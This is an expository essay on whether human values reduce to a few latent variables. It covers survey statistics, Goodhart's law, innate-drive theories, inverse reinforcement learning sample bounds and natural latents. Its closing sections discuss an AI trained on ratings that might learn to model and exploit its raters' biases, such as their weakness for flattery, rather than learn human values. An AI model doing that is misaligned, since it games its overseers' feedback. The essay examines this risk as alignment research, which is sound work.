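# Whether Human Values Reduce to a Few Latent Variables That Proxies Can Track

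## What it means for values to depend on a few variables

Whether human values reduce to a few latent variables depends on how complicated people's wants are, and it affects how much can be achieved by aiming at a simple measure of them. The question comes up in psychology, economics, public policy and AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want them to pursue. Some researchers hold that what people value depends on a small number of underlying quantities, so a well-chosen measure could track it closely. Others hold that people value many things that can't be reduced to one another, so any simple measure leaves something out. The disagreement has little practical effect until someone tries to raise the measure instead of only reading it.

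Somerville, Massachusetts, has such a measure. In 2011 it became the first municipality in the United States to survey its residents on their happiness, according to the City of Somerville's *SomerStat* page. Almost 7,000 people answered. Their average rating was 7.5 out of 10, according to WBUR's *Somervillians Rate Their Happiness 7.5 Out Of 10* (2011). Tara Acker, who directed the mayor's analytics team, told CBS News that she hoped to learn what makes people happy, such as bike trails or a lack of potholes, and to turn the answer into policy. Over the next two surveys the average rose to 7.7 and then 7.8, while residents' ratings of particular city services slipped a little, according to The Somerville Times' *Somerville's 2015 Happiness report findings released*. The City of Somerville's *Somerville 2025 Happiness Survey Released* (2025) again described residents as highly satisfied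 with life in the city, though they also wanted better pavements, fewer rats and cheaper housing.

A value function is a rule that assigns to each state of the world how good it is according to a particular person. Suppose that a Somerville resident has one, which covers rats, rent and much else. Nobody can observe it directly, so the city uses a proxy, a measurable or learnable quantity that stands in for the value function. Here the proxy is the average answer on a ten-point scale. Psychologists would add a latent variable, a quantity that nobody observes directly and that they infer from the things it is supposed to explain. In this case it is satisfaction with life, which they infer from people's answers to several questions at once. The latent variable need not match the value function either, because the resident may care about strangers' welfare, or about not living under an illusion,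 and neither has to affect how satisfied she feels.

### Factor analysis and principal component analysis

Researchers mostly infer latent variables with two related techniques, both of which start from a table with a row for each person and a column for each question. The Satisfaction with Life Scale is a small example, with five statements that people rate from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). *Psychometric properties of the Swedish version of the satisfaction with life scale* (Garcia, Al Nima and colleagues, 2021) analysed the answers of 264 people with mental illness in Sweden. The table below gives its correlations among three of the statements. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of answers have a perfect positive linear relation, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. The last column is calculated from the correlations.

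| Statement | Correlation with 1 | Correlation with 2 | Correlation with 3 | Loading on first component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. In most ways my life is close to my ideal | 1 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
| 2. The conditions of my life are excellent | 0.72 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.87 |
| 3. I am satisfied with my life | 0.75 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.88 |

Principal component analysis replaces the columns with weighted sums of them. It first rescales each column so that its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1, which gives the three statements a total variance of 3. It then finds the weighted sum that varies most from person to person, under the rule that the squared weights add up to 1. That sum is the first principal component. Here the weights are 0.60, 0.56 and 0.57, close to a plain average of the three answers, and the component has a variance of 2.39. The component is said to "explain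 80% of the variance" because 2.39 divided by 3 is 0.80.

A loading is the correlation between a statement and the component. Its square is the share of that statement's variance that the component explains, which here is roughly 85%, 76% and 78%, or 80% on average. Predicting all three answers from each person's score on the component would therefore produce squared errors about a fifth as large as those from always guessing the average answer.

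The remaining 20% can also be meaningful. A second component accounts for 13% and is almost entirely the gap between statements 2 and 3, so it reflects whether people call their conditions excellent but are not satisfied, or the reverse. Share of variance also doesn't measure importance. If everyone in a city has clean water, it adds nothing to the variance of any survey there, but the residents would still give up a lot to keep it.

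Factor analysis begins with a model of where the answers come from. In the one-factor version, the answer to item $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i,$$

where $f$ is the latent variable, $\lambda_i$ is the item's loading, and $e_i$ is whatever is peculiar to that item, careless answering included. If the $e_i$ are unrelated to one another, then the correlation between items $i$ and $j$ has to equal $\lambda_i \lambda_j$. Loadings of 0.93, 0.77 and 0.80 reproduce the table (0.93 × 0.77 is 0.72, and so on). The factor then accounts for 70% of the variance, less than the component's 80%, because the model sets each item's private part aside. Published figures often blur this difference: Garcia and colleagues, like many psychologists, ran a principal component analysis under the name of exploratory factor analysis.

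With three items, the good fit is not evidence for the model, because three loadings can nearly always reproduce three correlations. With five items, the model can fail. When Garcia and colleagues fitted it to the whole scale, a chi-square test rejected an exact single factor. They still kept the single factor because other fit indices looked good and the test readily rejects models in large samples, although their sample of 264 people was not very large. Neither technique can show whether $f$ causes the answers.

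The percentage also depends on which questions are asked and who answers them. With all five statements included, the Swedish figure drops from 80% to 65%. López-Ortega, Torres-Castro and Rosas-Carrasco (2016), in *Psychometric properties of the Satisfaction with Life Scale (SWLS)*, got 54% from 13,220 Mexicans aged 50 or over, who chose among three answers instead of seven. The way the statements were selected also partly explains why the finished scale has a single strong factor. According to *Validation of Subjective Well-Being Measures Using Item Response Theory*, the psychologist Ed Diener and his colleagues, who made the scale, began with 48 items, kept ten that loaded at 0.60 or above on a common factor, and cut those to five.

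If values depend on a few variables, a survey can measure them with fewer questions. The Government Statistical Service's *Personal wellbeing harmonised standard*, which guides official surveys in the United Kingdom, lists four questions. It advises anyone without room for all four to keep the ones on life satisfaction and on whether life feels worthwhile, because those correlate best with the overall measure. Asking fewer questions still loses some information. *Changes in life satisfaction over six years in the general population* cites studies in which a one-question measure correlated at 0.73 and 0.67 with the five-item scale, so the two share about half their variance.

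### Three senses of "few"

The claim that human values are low-dimensional can mean three different things, and each can be true while the other two are false.

One meaning is low statistical dimension, where a few factors or components account for most of the variation in some set of data. Suppose that a city's richer neighbourhoods have safer streets, greener parks, drier houses and fewer rats, and do better on forty such aspects of life in all. A single component, roughly how rich a neighbourhood is, will then account for most of the variation across the city, because the forty aspects vary together with wealth. The residents still care about each of the forty for its own sake, and a full account of what makes a park or a house good would be very long. If the mayor spent money only on parks, the correlation between parks and the other aspects would begin to weaken.

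Another claim is that the number of attributes is small, where an attribute is one aspect of the world that the value function responds to, such as health or fairness. This can be true even if each attribute is complex. A collector who cares only about the beauty of pictures values one attribute. But if her pictures are measured on two hundred features of colour, line and subject, they may well vary in too many independent ways for a few components to summarise, and no one has a short rule that picks out the beautiful ones. *Complexity of value*, an article on the Alignment Forum, gives a similar example about "worthwhile happiness". An AI that has to work out what this means proposes a universe full of tiny programs receiving high rewards, then a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, then a person in a simulated world. Each time, its instructor has to add a condition that did not follow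 from the earlier ones.

The third claim is short description length: it takes little information to state the value function in full. Take an inspector who wants every one of a city's five thousand street lamps lit, and who minds each failure separately. That sentence is nearly the whole rule. Yet it responds to five thousand lamps, and if they fail independently, no handful of components will account for the record of failures. (One could reply that she cares about a single attribute, the number of lit lamps. In the same way one could say that everybody cares about a single attribute called goodness. Anyone who claims that the number is small owes a list.)

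*Complexity of value* describes a more extreme case of this kind. It mainly argues that human values have a long description in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a thing. It supports this with the philosopher William Frankena's long list of goods that people seem to want for their own sake, including knowledge, beauty, freedom, friendship and adventure. But it concedes that a very small program might pick out human values by re-running whole evolutionary histories until a species much like humanity appeared. The description would then be short even though every item on Frankena's list remained, but the program would need so much computing power that the short description would have no practical use.

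People easily confuse these claims. *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that a machine could learn what people want from their behaviour only if a few reward signals drive that behaviour, which is close to a claim about attributes. In support, one commenter pointed out that language models trained to write bad code also give false medical advice and defend Hitler, and that one or a few directions in the model's internal activity often control the change. Another commenter objected that such a direction only marks how good something is by standards the model has already learned. A model presumably has a direction for elephants too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending one number.

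The objection is right, and the first commenter largely accepted it. The commenter fell back on a guess about statistical dimension, that perhaps fewer than ten components would account for most of the variation in how people judge actions. The commenter also argued that a decent approximation of goodness fits in eight gigabytes, because a model of that size contains one. This sets an upper bound on the length of the description, but the description could still be very long.

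*The big picture of alignment talk part 1* argues that the human genome is too small to hold more than tens or hundreds of simple generators of value. A reader asked whether this contradicts the complexity of value. It doesn't necessarily, because the argument excludes what people learn from their surroundings, and that learning can add both attributes and information.

### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far concerns how well a proxy describes people when nobody is trying to change them. Under Goodhart's law, a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once people make it a target. Charles Goodhart, an economist writing about British monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical pattern tends to break down once someone uses it "for control purposes".

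The usual breakdown of the law comes from Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*. They imagine a regulator with a goal $G(s)$, which gives every state $s$ of the world a value. She knows too little to act on $G$, so she acts on a metric $M(s)$ and permits only the states in which $M(s)$ reaches some threshold $c$. Raising $c$ increases the optimisation pressure, that is, how strongly she selects or changes outcomes to raise the proxy. Things then go wrong in four ways. (The height and umbrella examples come from Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*.)

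- Regressional: the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for lucky noise. A coach who picks basketball players by height alone gets a team that plays worse than its height would suggest.
- Extremal: very high values of the proxy occur in conditions where the old relation no longer holds. A wind gauge reads too low once the wind exceeds what the instrument can tolerate.
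- Causal: the proxy and the goal went together, but raising the one does not raise the other. Carrying an umbrella does not make it rain.
- Adversarial: someone with different aims exploits the proxy. In colonial India, so the story goes, people bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

Each of these could plausibly affect Somerville's happiness score. The ward with the highest average probably scored that high partly because of who happened to reply that year. The relationship between satisfaction and a good life at averages between 7 and 8 may not hold in the conditions that would produce 9.9. Sending out the questionnaires in the first warm week of May might raise the scores without changing the city. If officials' pay depended on the score, some of them would find ways to coach the respondents.

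Manheim and Garrabrant regard the regressional effect as unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also the mildest of the four. If the goal and the noise both follow a bell curve with equal variance, a state ten points above the mean on the proxy will, on average, be five points above the mean on the goal. This is still a gain, but a smaller one than the proxy suggests. Demski and Garrabrant point out that adjusting the estimate for noise in advance corrects this overestimate, though in general it cannot add information the proxy lacks.

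They also roughly order the variants by how much optimisation it takes to bring them out, from least to most: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. The last two can appear with little or no warning. A proxy's good record under light optimisation is therefore weak evidence of how it will perform under heavy optimisation, and a correlation from a survey, where nobody was optimising for the proxy, is weaker still.

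The three senses of "few" have different implications for optimising a proxy. Low statistical dimension describes variation that has already been observed, and hard optimisation tends to go beyond the observed range. If values depended on only a few attributes, someone could at least try to measure them all, though each measure would itself be a proxy. If values had a short enough description, it might replace the proxy altogether, provided that someone could find it and had enough computing power to run it. Which of these three claims, if true of human values, would make a proxy safe to optimise, and how hard could one optimise it before it failed?

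## The case that a small set of drives underlies human values

The best-developed argument that values have few attributes comes from biology. According to this argument, genes can set up only a limited number of innate reward signals, and people come to want things only because of those signals. Anyone who could learn what the signals are and how a person weighs them would then have a proxy that leaves out nothing important.

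### From genes to reward signals

Much of the argument rests on an account of the brain by Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, and a steering subsystem, which is mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The learning subsystem's outputs are useless at first and improve with experience. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the cortex to an untrained neural network, as ready to learn driving as language, and describes the steering subsystem as a relatively static set of rules "hand-coded" by evolution.

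The steering subsystem sends reward signals to the learning subsystem, which affects what an animal learns to do. In an example that Byrnes admits is oversimplified, people and squirrels have similar learning algorithms in the cortex, but a human brainstem rewards gaining status and a squirrel's rewards burying nuts. Byrnes calls the components of this reward function innate drives. His examples include hunger, pain, disgust, curiosity, and the social instincts that he thinks lie behind the wish to act ethically. But a goal like getting out of debt comes from drives and learned knowledge together, because the brainstem has no concept of debt.

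Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argues in *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* that genes almost certainly can't wire in a goal like that directly. The concept of death probably doesn't form at a predictable place in the brain, so genes can't lay down a circuit that fires whenever someone thinks about death. Programmers have the same problem with AI, because they can't write code before training that will later find the network's concept of a tree. But the cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable position, so genes can attach a circuit to them that triggers reward when a person sees something like a cute face.

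Turner also points to people blind from birth, whose brains develop very different functional areas. A circuit tied to the usual location of the concept of a person would miss it in their brains, so they would lack whatever that circuit contributes to caring about others. Turner concludes that there is probably no such circuit.

Another argument is that the genome is too small to specify human values in detail. Byrnes compares roughly 25,000 genes with 100 trillion synapses. The genome's three billion base pairs, at two bits each, hold 750 megabytes, which must also encode how to build the rest of the body, including organs such as the liver. *The big picture of alignment talk part 1* uses this reasoning to estimate that there are at most tens or hundreds of simple generators of value.

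*Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck*, which Gunnar_Zarncke posted on 23 January 2026, argues that evolution compressed motivation into a few narrow channels, which let a tiny genetic change alter behaviour locally. For example, a mutation that strengthens the reward for sweetness could make an animal seek more fruit without changing its parenting. On this view, people's inconsistency, which others cite as a reason to despair of learning their values, is an expected result of lossy compression. If a brain sums up very different situations in the same few numbers, it will sometimes treat them alike when it shouldn't. Gunnar_Zarncke has Byrnes's drives in mind but doesn't commit to what the channels are, and expresses confidence in the direction of the argument but not in the numbers.

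### How many demonstrations a learner needs

The numbers come from inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches someone act and works out what reward would explain the behaviour. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine an expert moving through a series of states. Each state $s$ has $k$ features $\phi(s)$, each between 0 and 1, which the learner can see. In driving, one feature might be whether the car has just hit another, and a second whether it is in the middle lane. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

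$$R(s) = w \cdot \phi(s),$$

where the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. The learner knows the features but not the weights. A reward $t$ steps in the future counts for $\gamma^t$ as much as one now, so a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9 gives a horizon of about 10 steps and 0.99 one of about 100.

The learner watches $m$ demonstrations and averages how much of each feature the expert collected. It then searches for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that collects the same amounts. Whatever the true weights are, such a policy earns about as much reward as the expert does. Abbeel and Ng prove that the learner will come within $\varepsilon$ of the expert's total reward, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if

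$$m \ge \frac{2k}{(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}.$$

The post sets $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 and $\delta$ to 0.05. With ten features and the short horizon, the fraction is 20 divided by 0.0001, or 200,000. Multiplying this by the logarithm of 400, which is 5.99, gives about 1.2 million demonstrations. With a thousand features the number rises to about 210 million, and with the long horizon as well it passes 20 billion. If complex values need that many samples, the post says, "we are doomed", but a low-dimensional bottleneck would cut the number by a factor of about 177.

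This doesn't follow, because Abbeel and Ng's theorem gives a sufficient number of demonstrations, and the post treats that number as necessary. The theorem doesn't rule out that fewer would be enough.

In this case a shorter ladder does reach. Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, analyse nearly the same problem and get a bound without the factor $k$ in front:

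$$m \ge \frac{2}{(\varepsilon'(1-\gamma))^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon'$ is a third of $\varepsilon$ if the learner makes no other errors. They believed that the improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's own algorithm, and *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) states that it does. The table works out both formulas with the post's settings.

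| Features | Horizon | Abbeel and Ng | Syed and Schapire |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10 steps | 1.2 million | 1.1 million |
| 1,000 | about 10 steps | 210 million | 1.9 million |
| 10 | about 100 steps | 120 million | 110 million |
| 1,000 | about 100 steps | 21 billion | 190 million |

Going from 10 features to 1,000 now multiplies the number by 1.8 instead of 177. (Syed and Schapire assume that the learner knows which features are good and which are bad. Dropping that assumption roughly doubles the number of features, which raises their figures by 12% at most.)

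The results differ because Abbeel and Ng require the combined error across all the features to be small, so with a thousand features each average has to be very precise. But the weights add up to at most 1, so no single average needs to be more than roughly right. The same demonstrations also serve for every feature, so adding features doesn't require many more demonstrations, just as a city that adds questions to its happiness survey doesn't need many more residents to answer it.

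The choice of $\varepsilon$ also inflates the figures. The post describes 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but in the theorem $\varepsilon$ is an amount of total reward. With the long horizon that total can reach 100, so the calculation requires a learner within 0.1% of the maximum. If the learner may instead fall short by 10% of the maximum, then for a thousand features Abbeel and Ng's formula gives about 2.1 million demonstrations at either horizon, and Syed and Schapire's gives about 19,000.

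To show that complex values can't be learned, one would need a lower bound, a proof that no method gets by with fewer samples. Lower bounds do exist for inverse reinforcement learning. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, consider a learner that wants to find every reward function compatible with the expert's behaviour. They prove that the samples it needs grow at least as fast as

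$$\frac{H^3SA}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\log\frac{1}{\delta} + S\right),$$

with $S$ states, $A$ actions and a horizon of $H$ steps. *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives one of order $n \log n$ for a family of problems with $n$ states. Neither formula contains the number of features.

They do help a weaker version of the post's argument. The real world has far too many states to learn about one by one, so what a learner finds out in one state has to carry over to others. A short list of attributes would allow that, but so would knowing a lot about people beforehand. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a learner that chooses the situations in which it sees a demonstration. The paper bounds the expected number of demonstrations by the learner's initial uncertainty divided by the least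 it can expect to learn from each one. A learner that starts with little uncertainty could therefore need few demonstrations, however many attributes there are.

Two assumptions in Abbeel and Ng's paper matter more for human values than any of these numbers. The first is that someone has already listed the features. That is feasible for driving, but for a whole human life, writing the list is most of the problem, and knowing a thousand of the features would be a great achievement. Abbeel and Ng remark that the true reward in driving may be "personal happiness", but the algorithm can't use that until someone models it as a function of the states.

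The other assumption is that matching the expert is good enough. Their algorithm doesn't need to recover the true weights, but Syed and Schapire point out that it guarantees a result close to the expert's, so it will do neither much worse nor much better. If it learned from a smoker who wants to quit, it would copy the smoking.

### Simple rewards and complicated wants

A commenter on *Value learning needs a low dimensional bottleneck* objected that even if the brain has only a few reward signals, this doesn't make the resulting values simple, because what a brain learns depends on its experience as well as its rewards. An AI can learn complicated values from complicated training data even when its loss function, the score that training reduces, is simple. Likewise, a child with simple innate rewards could learn complicated values from growing up in a complicated family. The commenter also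 doubted that the genetic bottleneck was needed to explain whatever simplicity values have, since any effective learning algorithm already favours simple solutions.

Byrnes agrees with the core of this objection, which is a problem for a post that relies on his account. He explained his view in a comment on *The heritability of human values*, an essay by the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller. A person may like a brand of chocolate, the Charles River, a neighbour called Dani and 5,000 other things, but nobody thinks there are 5,000 genes for them. Genes for taste contribute to liking the chocolate, and genes behind a sense of beauty contribute to liking the river, but a first kiss on the riverbank would contribute too. Byrnes guesses that describing the innate reward circuitry would take thousands of lines of pseudocode (an informal sketch of a program), and that describing an adult's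 desires would take millions or billions.

Those are guesses, but they imply a large gap between the drives and the wants. Thousands of lines also don't suggest a very short list of drives. Byrnes objects to calling the circuitry crude, and his examples alone include more than a dozen drives.

*Computational anatomy of human values* (2023) goes further and proposes that values are mainly linguistic concepts that the cortex learns from language, and that simple reward signals then help tie them to behaviour. If so, most of the content of a value such as justice comes from what people have said about it. The essay describes itself as speculative and "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects", so it is better evidence that the position is coherent than that it is true.

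One reply from defenders of the bottleneck, made in the comments on the post, is that each dimension's description length may be high, "but not arbitrarily high". This is true, but it gives up the claim that the description is short and keeps only the claim that the attributes are few. It also assumes that a learned want is part of an existing dimension rather than a new one. Suppose a drive for company leads someone to befriend Dani. If she values Dani only as a source of company, an equally charming replacement would do, and Dani adds nothing to the list of attributes. If she would refuse the exchange, as most people probably would, she values Dani in particular, even though a drive for company started the friendship.

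A better reply is that the drives keep influencing people throughout life. Miller argues that values are heritable and that the heritability of behavioural traits tends to rise with age. One might expect it to fall if genes supplied only a few crude rewards and experience shaped everything else. Byrnes finds the rise unsurprising, because people need time to encounter the ideas that their reward functions favour. Someone disposed to authoritarian ideas won't hold them as a child if she has never heard them, but by adulthood she will have heard them and found them appealing. People with similar reward functions would thus come to live in similar ways.

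That is decent evidence that innate rewards constrain what people end up wanting. But we can learn little from it about how many things they want. Heritability is the share of the variation between people that goes with differences in their genes, and a value that everyone shares adds nothing to that variation.

Miller also cites the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, whose view could help the defenders. They hold that genes rely on regularities in the environment to supply much of what a brain needs. Every child grows up among solid objects, other people and the same few problems of cooperation. Because much of this rich experience is the same for everyone, the values people learn from it may have a lot in common. This would help a machine that learned from many people at once, though there could still be many shared values.

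Turner's argument supports the bottleneck argument's premise but undercuts its conclusion. If genes can't refer to the concept of family, the innate machinery has to be fairly simple. But then love of one's family can't be an innate channel. It has to form during life from cruder signals, and someone who knew all those signals would still have to find out which values developed from them.

Other commenters on Turner's essay thought he underrated the role of genes. One proposed that an innate circuit only needs to identify its target roughly, at the right moment. A newly hatched chick has a simple detector for large things that move and stay nearby, which are nearly always its parents. The learning part of its brain then comes to recognise those particular parents. Before that happens, the chick can imprint on a human or a glider instead. Turner replied that imprinting relies on what the chick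 can see, so it doesn't show that genes can locate a learned concept.

Another commenter argued that bodies had circuits for hunger, danger and reproduction long before there was a cortex, and that the cortex learns to predict the signals from those circuits, so the learned idea of a dangerous-looking person with a weapon is already linked to fear. Turner conceded that his essay should have discussed this, but he asked for evidence that the mechanism extends to abstract concepts. He had estimated a 4% chance that genes can access several interesting mental events, raised it to 8% after a conversation, and later lowered it to 3%.

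If Turner is right, evolution built in only a few drives, and learning accounts for more of what people want. His critics think evolution built in more. On either view, the biology makes it likely that people have far fewer drives than wants, but it doesn't show that the value function responds only to the drives.

### The elbow test

Gunnar_Zarncke proposes estimating the number of dimensions, $k$, by asking a person to choose between pairs of options that bear on their values, fitting a model to the first $N$ choices, and measuring how well it predicts the rest. As $N$ grows, accuracy should climb and then level off, with the bend in the curve (the "elbow") somewhere between order $k \log k$ and order $k^2$ comparisons. For $k$ of about 10, Zarncke expects the elbow at roughly 150 comparisons. For $k$ of 1,000, the same two expressions give about 7,000 and a million, so the test could in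 principle tell the two cases apart even though the constants are unknown. Zarncke's post and the comments under it contain no report of anyone running the test.

The figure of 150 comparisons also shows how loose the earlier calculation was. For the same ten dimensions, the post's reading of Abbeel and Ng's formula requires 1.2 million demonstrations, 8,000 times as many. Comparisons and demonstrations are different kinds of evidence, but that difference is unlikely to account for so large a gap.

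An early elbow in accuracy would be some evidence for the low-dimensional view, but it could have other causes. People answer inconsistently, and accuracy can't exceed the rate at which they agree with their own earlier answers. The questions might also cover a narrow range, such as forty ways of asking about fairness. A model with only ten adjustable weights will level off early whatever the person is like, so the test needs a model that can represent more complex values.

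A less obvious problem arises if the model can already predict what most people want, as a language model can. It won't need any comparisons to predict that somebody prefers a healthy child to a sick one. The model would then use the 150 answers to learn how this person differs from others, and an early elbow would show that people differ in few ways. Such low statistical dimension is compatible with a very long list of shared values. To test the number of attributes, an experimenter would have to start with a model that lacks this information about most people, or ask about options that separate attributes that usually occur together.

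### What a few drives would mean for proxies

If a dozen drives account for everything people value, a proxy that covers all of them can go wrong only by measuring a drive badly or by giving the drives the wrong weights. A proxy with the wrong weights is a tradeoff proxy. Its errors should be systematic, and correcting one weight should improve its judgements in many situations. A proxy fitted to people in Somerville should need only new weights to work in Lagos. A subset proxy, which leaves out a drive, would do worse, but the list is short enough that someone would probably notice the omission.

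If there are instead few drives but many wants, as Byrnes and Turner think, a proxy built from the reward signals should follow people's wants quite well in ordinary life, because the wants grew out of those signals under ordinary conditions. Under heavy optimisation pressure, it should fail in the way that imprinting fails. The easiest way to set off the signal for company may be a machine that smiles and nods, just as a chick can imprint on a glider, and the person who wanted to see Dani will object. Having few signals makes this worse, because an optimiser has fewer to satisfy.

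A proxy learned from people's choices would avoid some of this, because choices reflect the wants as well as the signals. It should keep improving well past 150 comparisons, and its failures should involve particular things that its data never covered. The post warns that a wrong map of the bottleneck's structure "can still kill us", and it doesn't claim that a small $k$ makes a proxy safe.

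## The case that values are natural abstractions

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, looks for simplicity in the world that brains have to predict rather than in the brain's own drives. His natural abstraction hypothesis is that the world has a limited number of useful concepts, which people and AI systems both end up using. If what people value is one of those concepts, an AI could learn it from very different kinds of measurements, without anyone first writing out a list of features.

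A litre of air contains about $2.5 \times 10^{22}$ molecules, each with its own position and velocity. To predict whether a box of air will burst, someone across the room needs only its temperature, pressure and volume. The other details are useless to her because each collision magnifies any small uncertainty about the molecules' paths. Soon the only useful information left is what the collisions conserve, such as total energy.

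Wentworth divides the hypothesis into three claims. The first, abstractability, is that most physical systems resemble the gas, in that everything relevant to predicting things far away fits in a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself. The second, human-compatibility, is that these summaries are the concepts people ordinarily use, such as trees and cars. The third, convergence, is that a wide range of minds learn roughly the same summaries.

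He has some evidence for abstractability from simulated networks of randomly connected variables. He compared pairs of distant neighbourhoods with 110 variables each and found that what they shared had 3 to 10 dimensions, depending on how one counts. These simulations don't test human-compatibility, because people have no everyday concepts for the parts of a random network.

### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two observers who make the same predictions, but think in different concepts, can be sure of translating between them. Their answer is a kind of latent variable that meets two conditions. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be parts of a system and $\Lambda$ a latent variable. Mediation requires that the parts carry no information about one another once $\Lambda$ is known:

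$$P(X_1,\dots,X_n \mid \Lambda) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid \Lambda).$$

Redundancy requires that each part, taken alone, nearly settles what $\Lambda$ is:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } i,$$

where $H$ is entropy, the uncertainty that remains, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A variable that meets both conditions is a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is the standard example, because any sizeable chunk of the gas reveals it, and distant chunks have nothing else in common. The one-factor model of the Satisfaction with Life Scale has mediation built in, since its factor accounts for all the correlation between the statements. But it lacks redundancy, because no single answer settles how satisfied someone is.

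Suppose someone sets a bath to one of eight whole-degree temperatures from 36 to 43, all equally likely, so identifying the setting takes three bits of information. Fifty thermometers hang in the water, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of one degree. The readings are independent given the setting, so mediation holds exactly. Redundancy fails badly, because one reading leaves about 1.7 of the three bits unknown on average. But if we split the thermometers into two batches of 25 and treat each batch as one part, a batch's average is typically off by only 0.2 degrees. That average identifies the setting about 99 times in 100 and leaves only 0.04 bits unknown. The setting is therefore very nearly a natural latent over the two batches. Wentworth and Lorell recommend the same grouping for a die of unknown bias, with 1,000 rolls split into two halves.

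Other variables meet only one of the two conditions. It is fairly easy to tell from either batch whether the bath is above 39 degrees, but knowing this doesn't make the batches independent, since they will still tend to agree, both reading 41 or both reading 43. Knowing both the setting and the first thermometer's error does make them independent, but that error can't be worked out from the second batch.

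Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the setting, while Bob uses some other variable that meets both conditions equally well. Bob's variable can be worked out from either batch alone, so it contains only information that the two batches share. Whatever they share comes from the setting, so the setting must determine Bob's variable. The same argument with the roles swapped shows that Bob's variable determines the setting. If the conditions hold with small errors, the uncertainty about one variable given the other is at most the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, which here is less than 0.1 bits.

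Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. If Alice wants a guarantee that her variable is a function of Bob's, whatever mediating variable he uses, then hers must be a natural latent. Bob could use either batch as his variable, since conditioning on either one makes the two batches independent. Alice must therefore be able to get her variable from each batch alone.

The bath example is simple because its settings are discrete. If the temperature could take any value, the two conditions would conflict. Either batch is enough to work out the temperature to the nearest degree, but that rounded value leaves some correlation between the batches unexplained, because both also carry information about the decimals. The exact temperature explains all of the correlation, but no batch is enough to determine it exactly. A looser definition, the stochastic natural latent, may suit such cases better.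 It requires only that once someone knows one part, the other parts add little information about the latent.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, which Wentworth and Lorell posted in 2025, suggests a fairly easy way to find stochastic natural latents in data by looking for three variables, each of which mediates between the other two. Its main claim was that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists too, with errors at most nine times as large. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. In August 2026 Lorell published a new proof, produced with language models and checked by computer, but it raised the factor from nine to 1,771. Commenters soon reduced it to 96. That bound is still too loose to be much use here, since an error of 0.04 bits could grow to almost four bits, more than the setting of the bath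 contains.

### From concepts to values

In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), Wentworth connects concepts to values by arguing that a person's value function takes its inputs from her world model, her picture of what exists and how it works. She cares about trees, friends and whether strangers are happy. These are all latent variables, which she has to infer from what she senses, such as the light reaching her eyes. She also wants the strangers to actually be happy, not just seem happy to her.

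This makes it hard to say what an AI should learn from her. Suppose it shows her pictures from several possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. One world has a genocide that no news camera has covered, so she sees nothing wrong and ranks it as high as the others. She ranks a world low when the pictures include mass graves on the news. The AI may then conclude that she prefers genocides that go unreported.

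To avoid this, the AI has to find whatever in the world her concepts refer to, but some of them refer to nothing. If she values the happiness of ghosts, it is unclear what would count as giving her what she wants. An AI that adopts her world model also adopts her mistakes, while one that uses its own model may have nothing in it that corresponds to what she cares about.

Natural latents would solve part of this problem. If a person's concept of a tree is a natural latent over two parts of the world, she and an AI make the same predictions about those parts, and the AI's own concepts explain how the parts are related, then the theorem guarantees that she could recover her concept from the AI's. The theorem doesn't help with concepts like ghosts. It tolerates small errors in mediation and redundancy, but it assumes that the two sets of predictions agree exactly, which is less likely the more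 the AI knows that she doesn't.

### Learning something better than the training data

Wentworth argues in *Alignment By Default* (2020) that if networks do pick up human concepts, training on a flawed proxy might produce better results than the proxy's flaws would suggest. He imagines a network that first learns to predict a large body of data and then trains on some record of what people want. This record is only a proxy. Ratings, for example, would also reflect the raters' tiredness and weakness for flattery.

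Wentworth suggests that noise in the ratings could help. If the ratings are noisy enough, "what is good for people" may fit them about as well as "what these raters reward". A network that already has a simple representation of human values can score well by using it, while an accurate model of the raters would be harder to learn. The network may therefore end up optimizing for human values, which are a better target than the ratings it was trained on.

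The data would have to be good enough to favour values over most other targets, but not so good that the network can learn how the raters behave. *Alignment By Default* concedes that there may be no level of data quality that meets both conditions. If there is one, collecting more ratings could make the result worse, because they would give the network enough information to model the raters.

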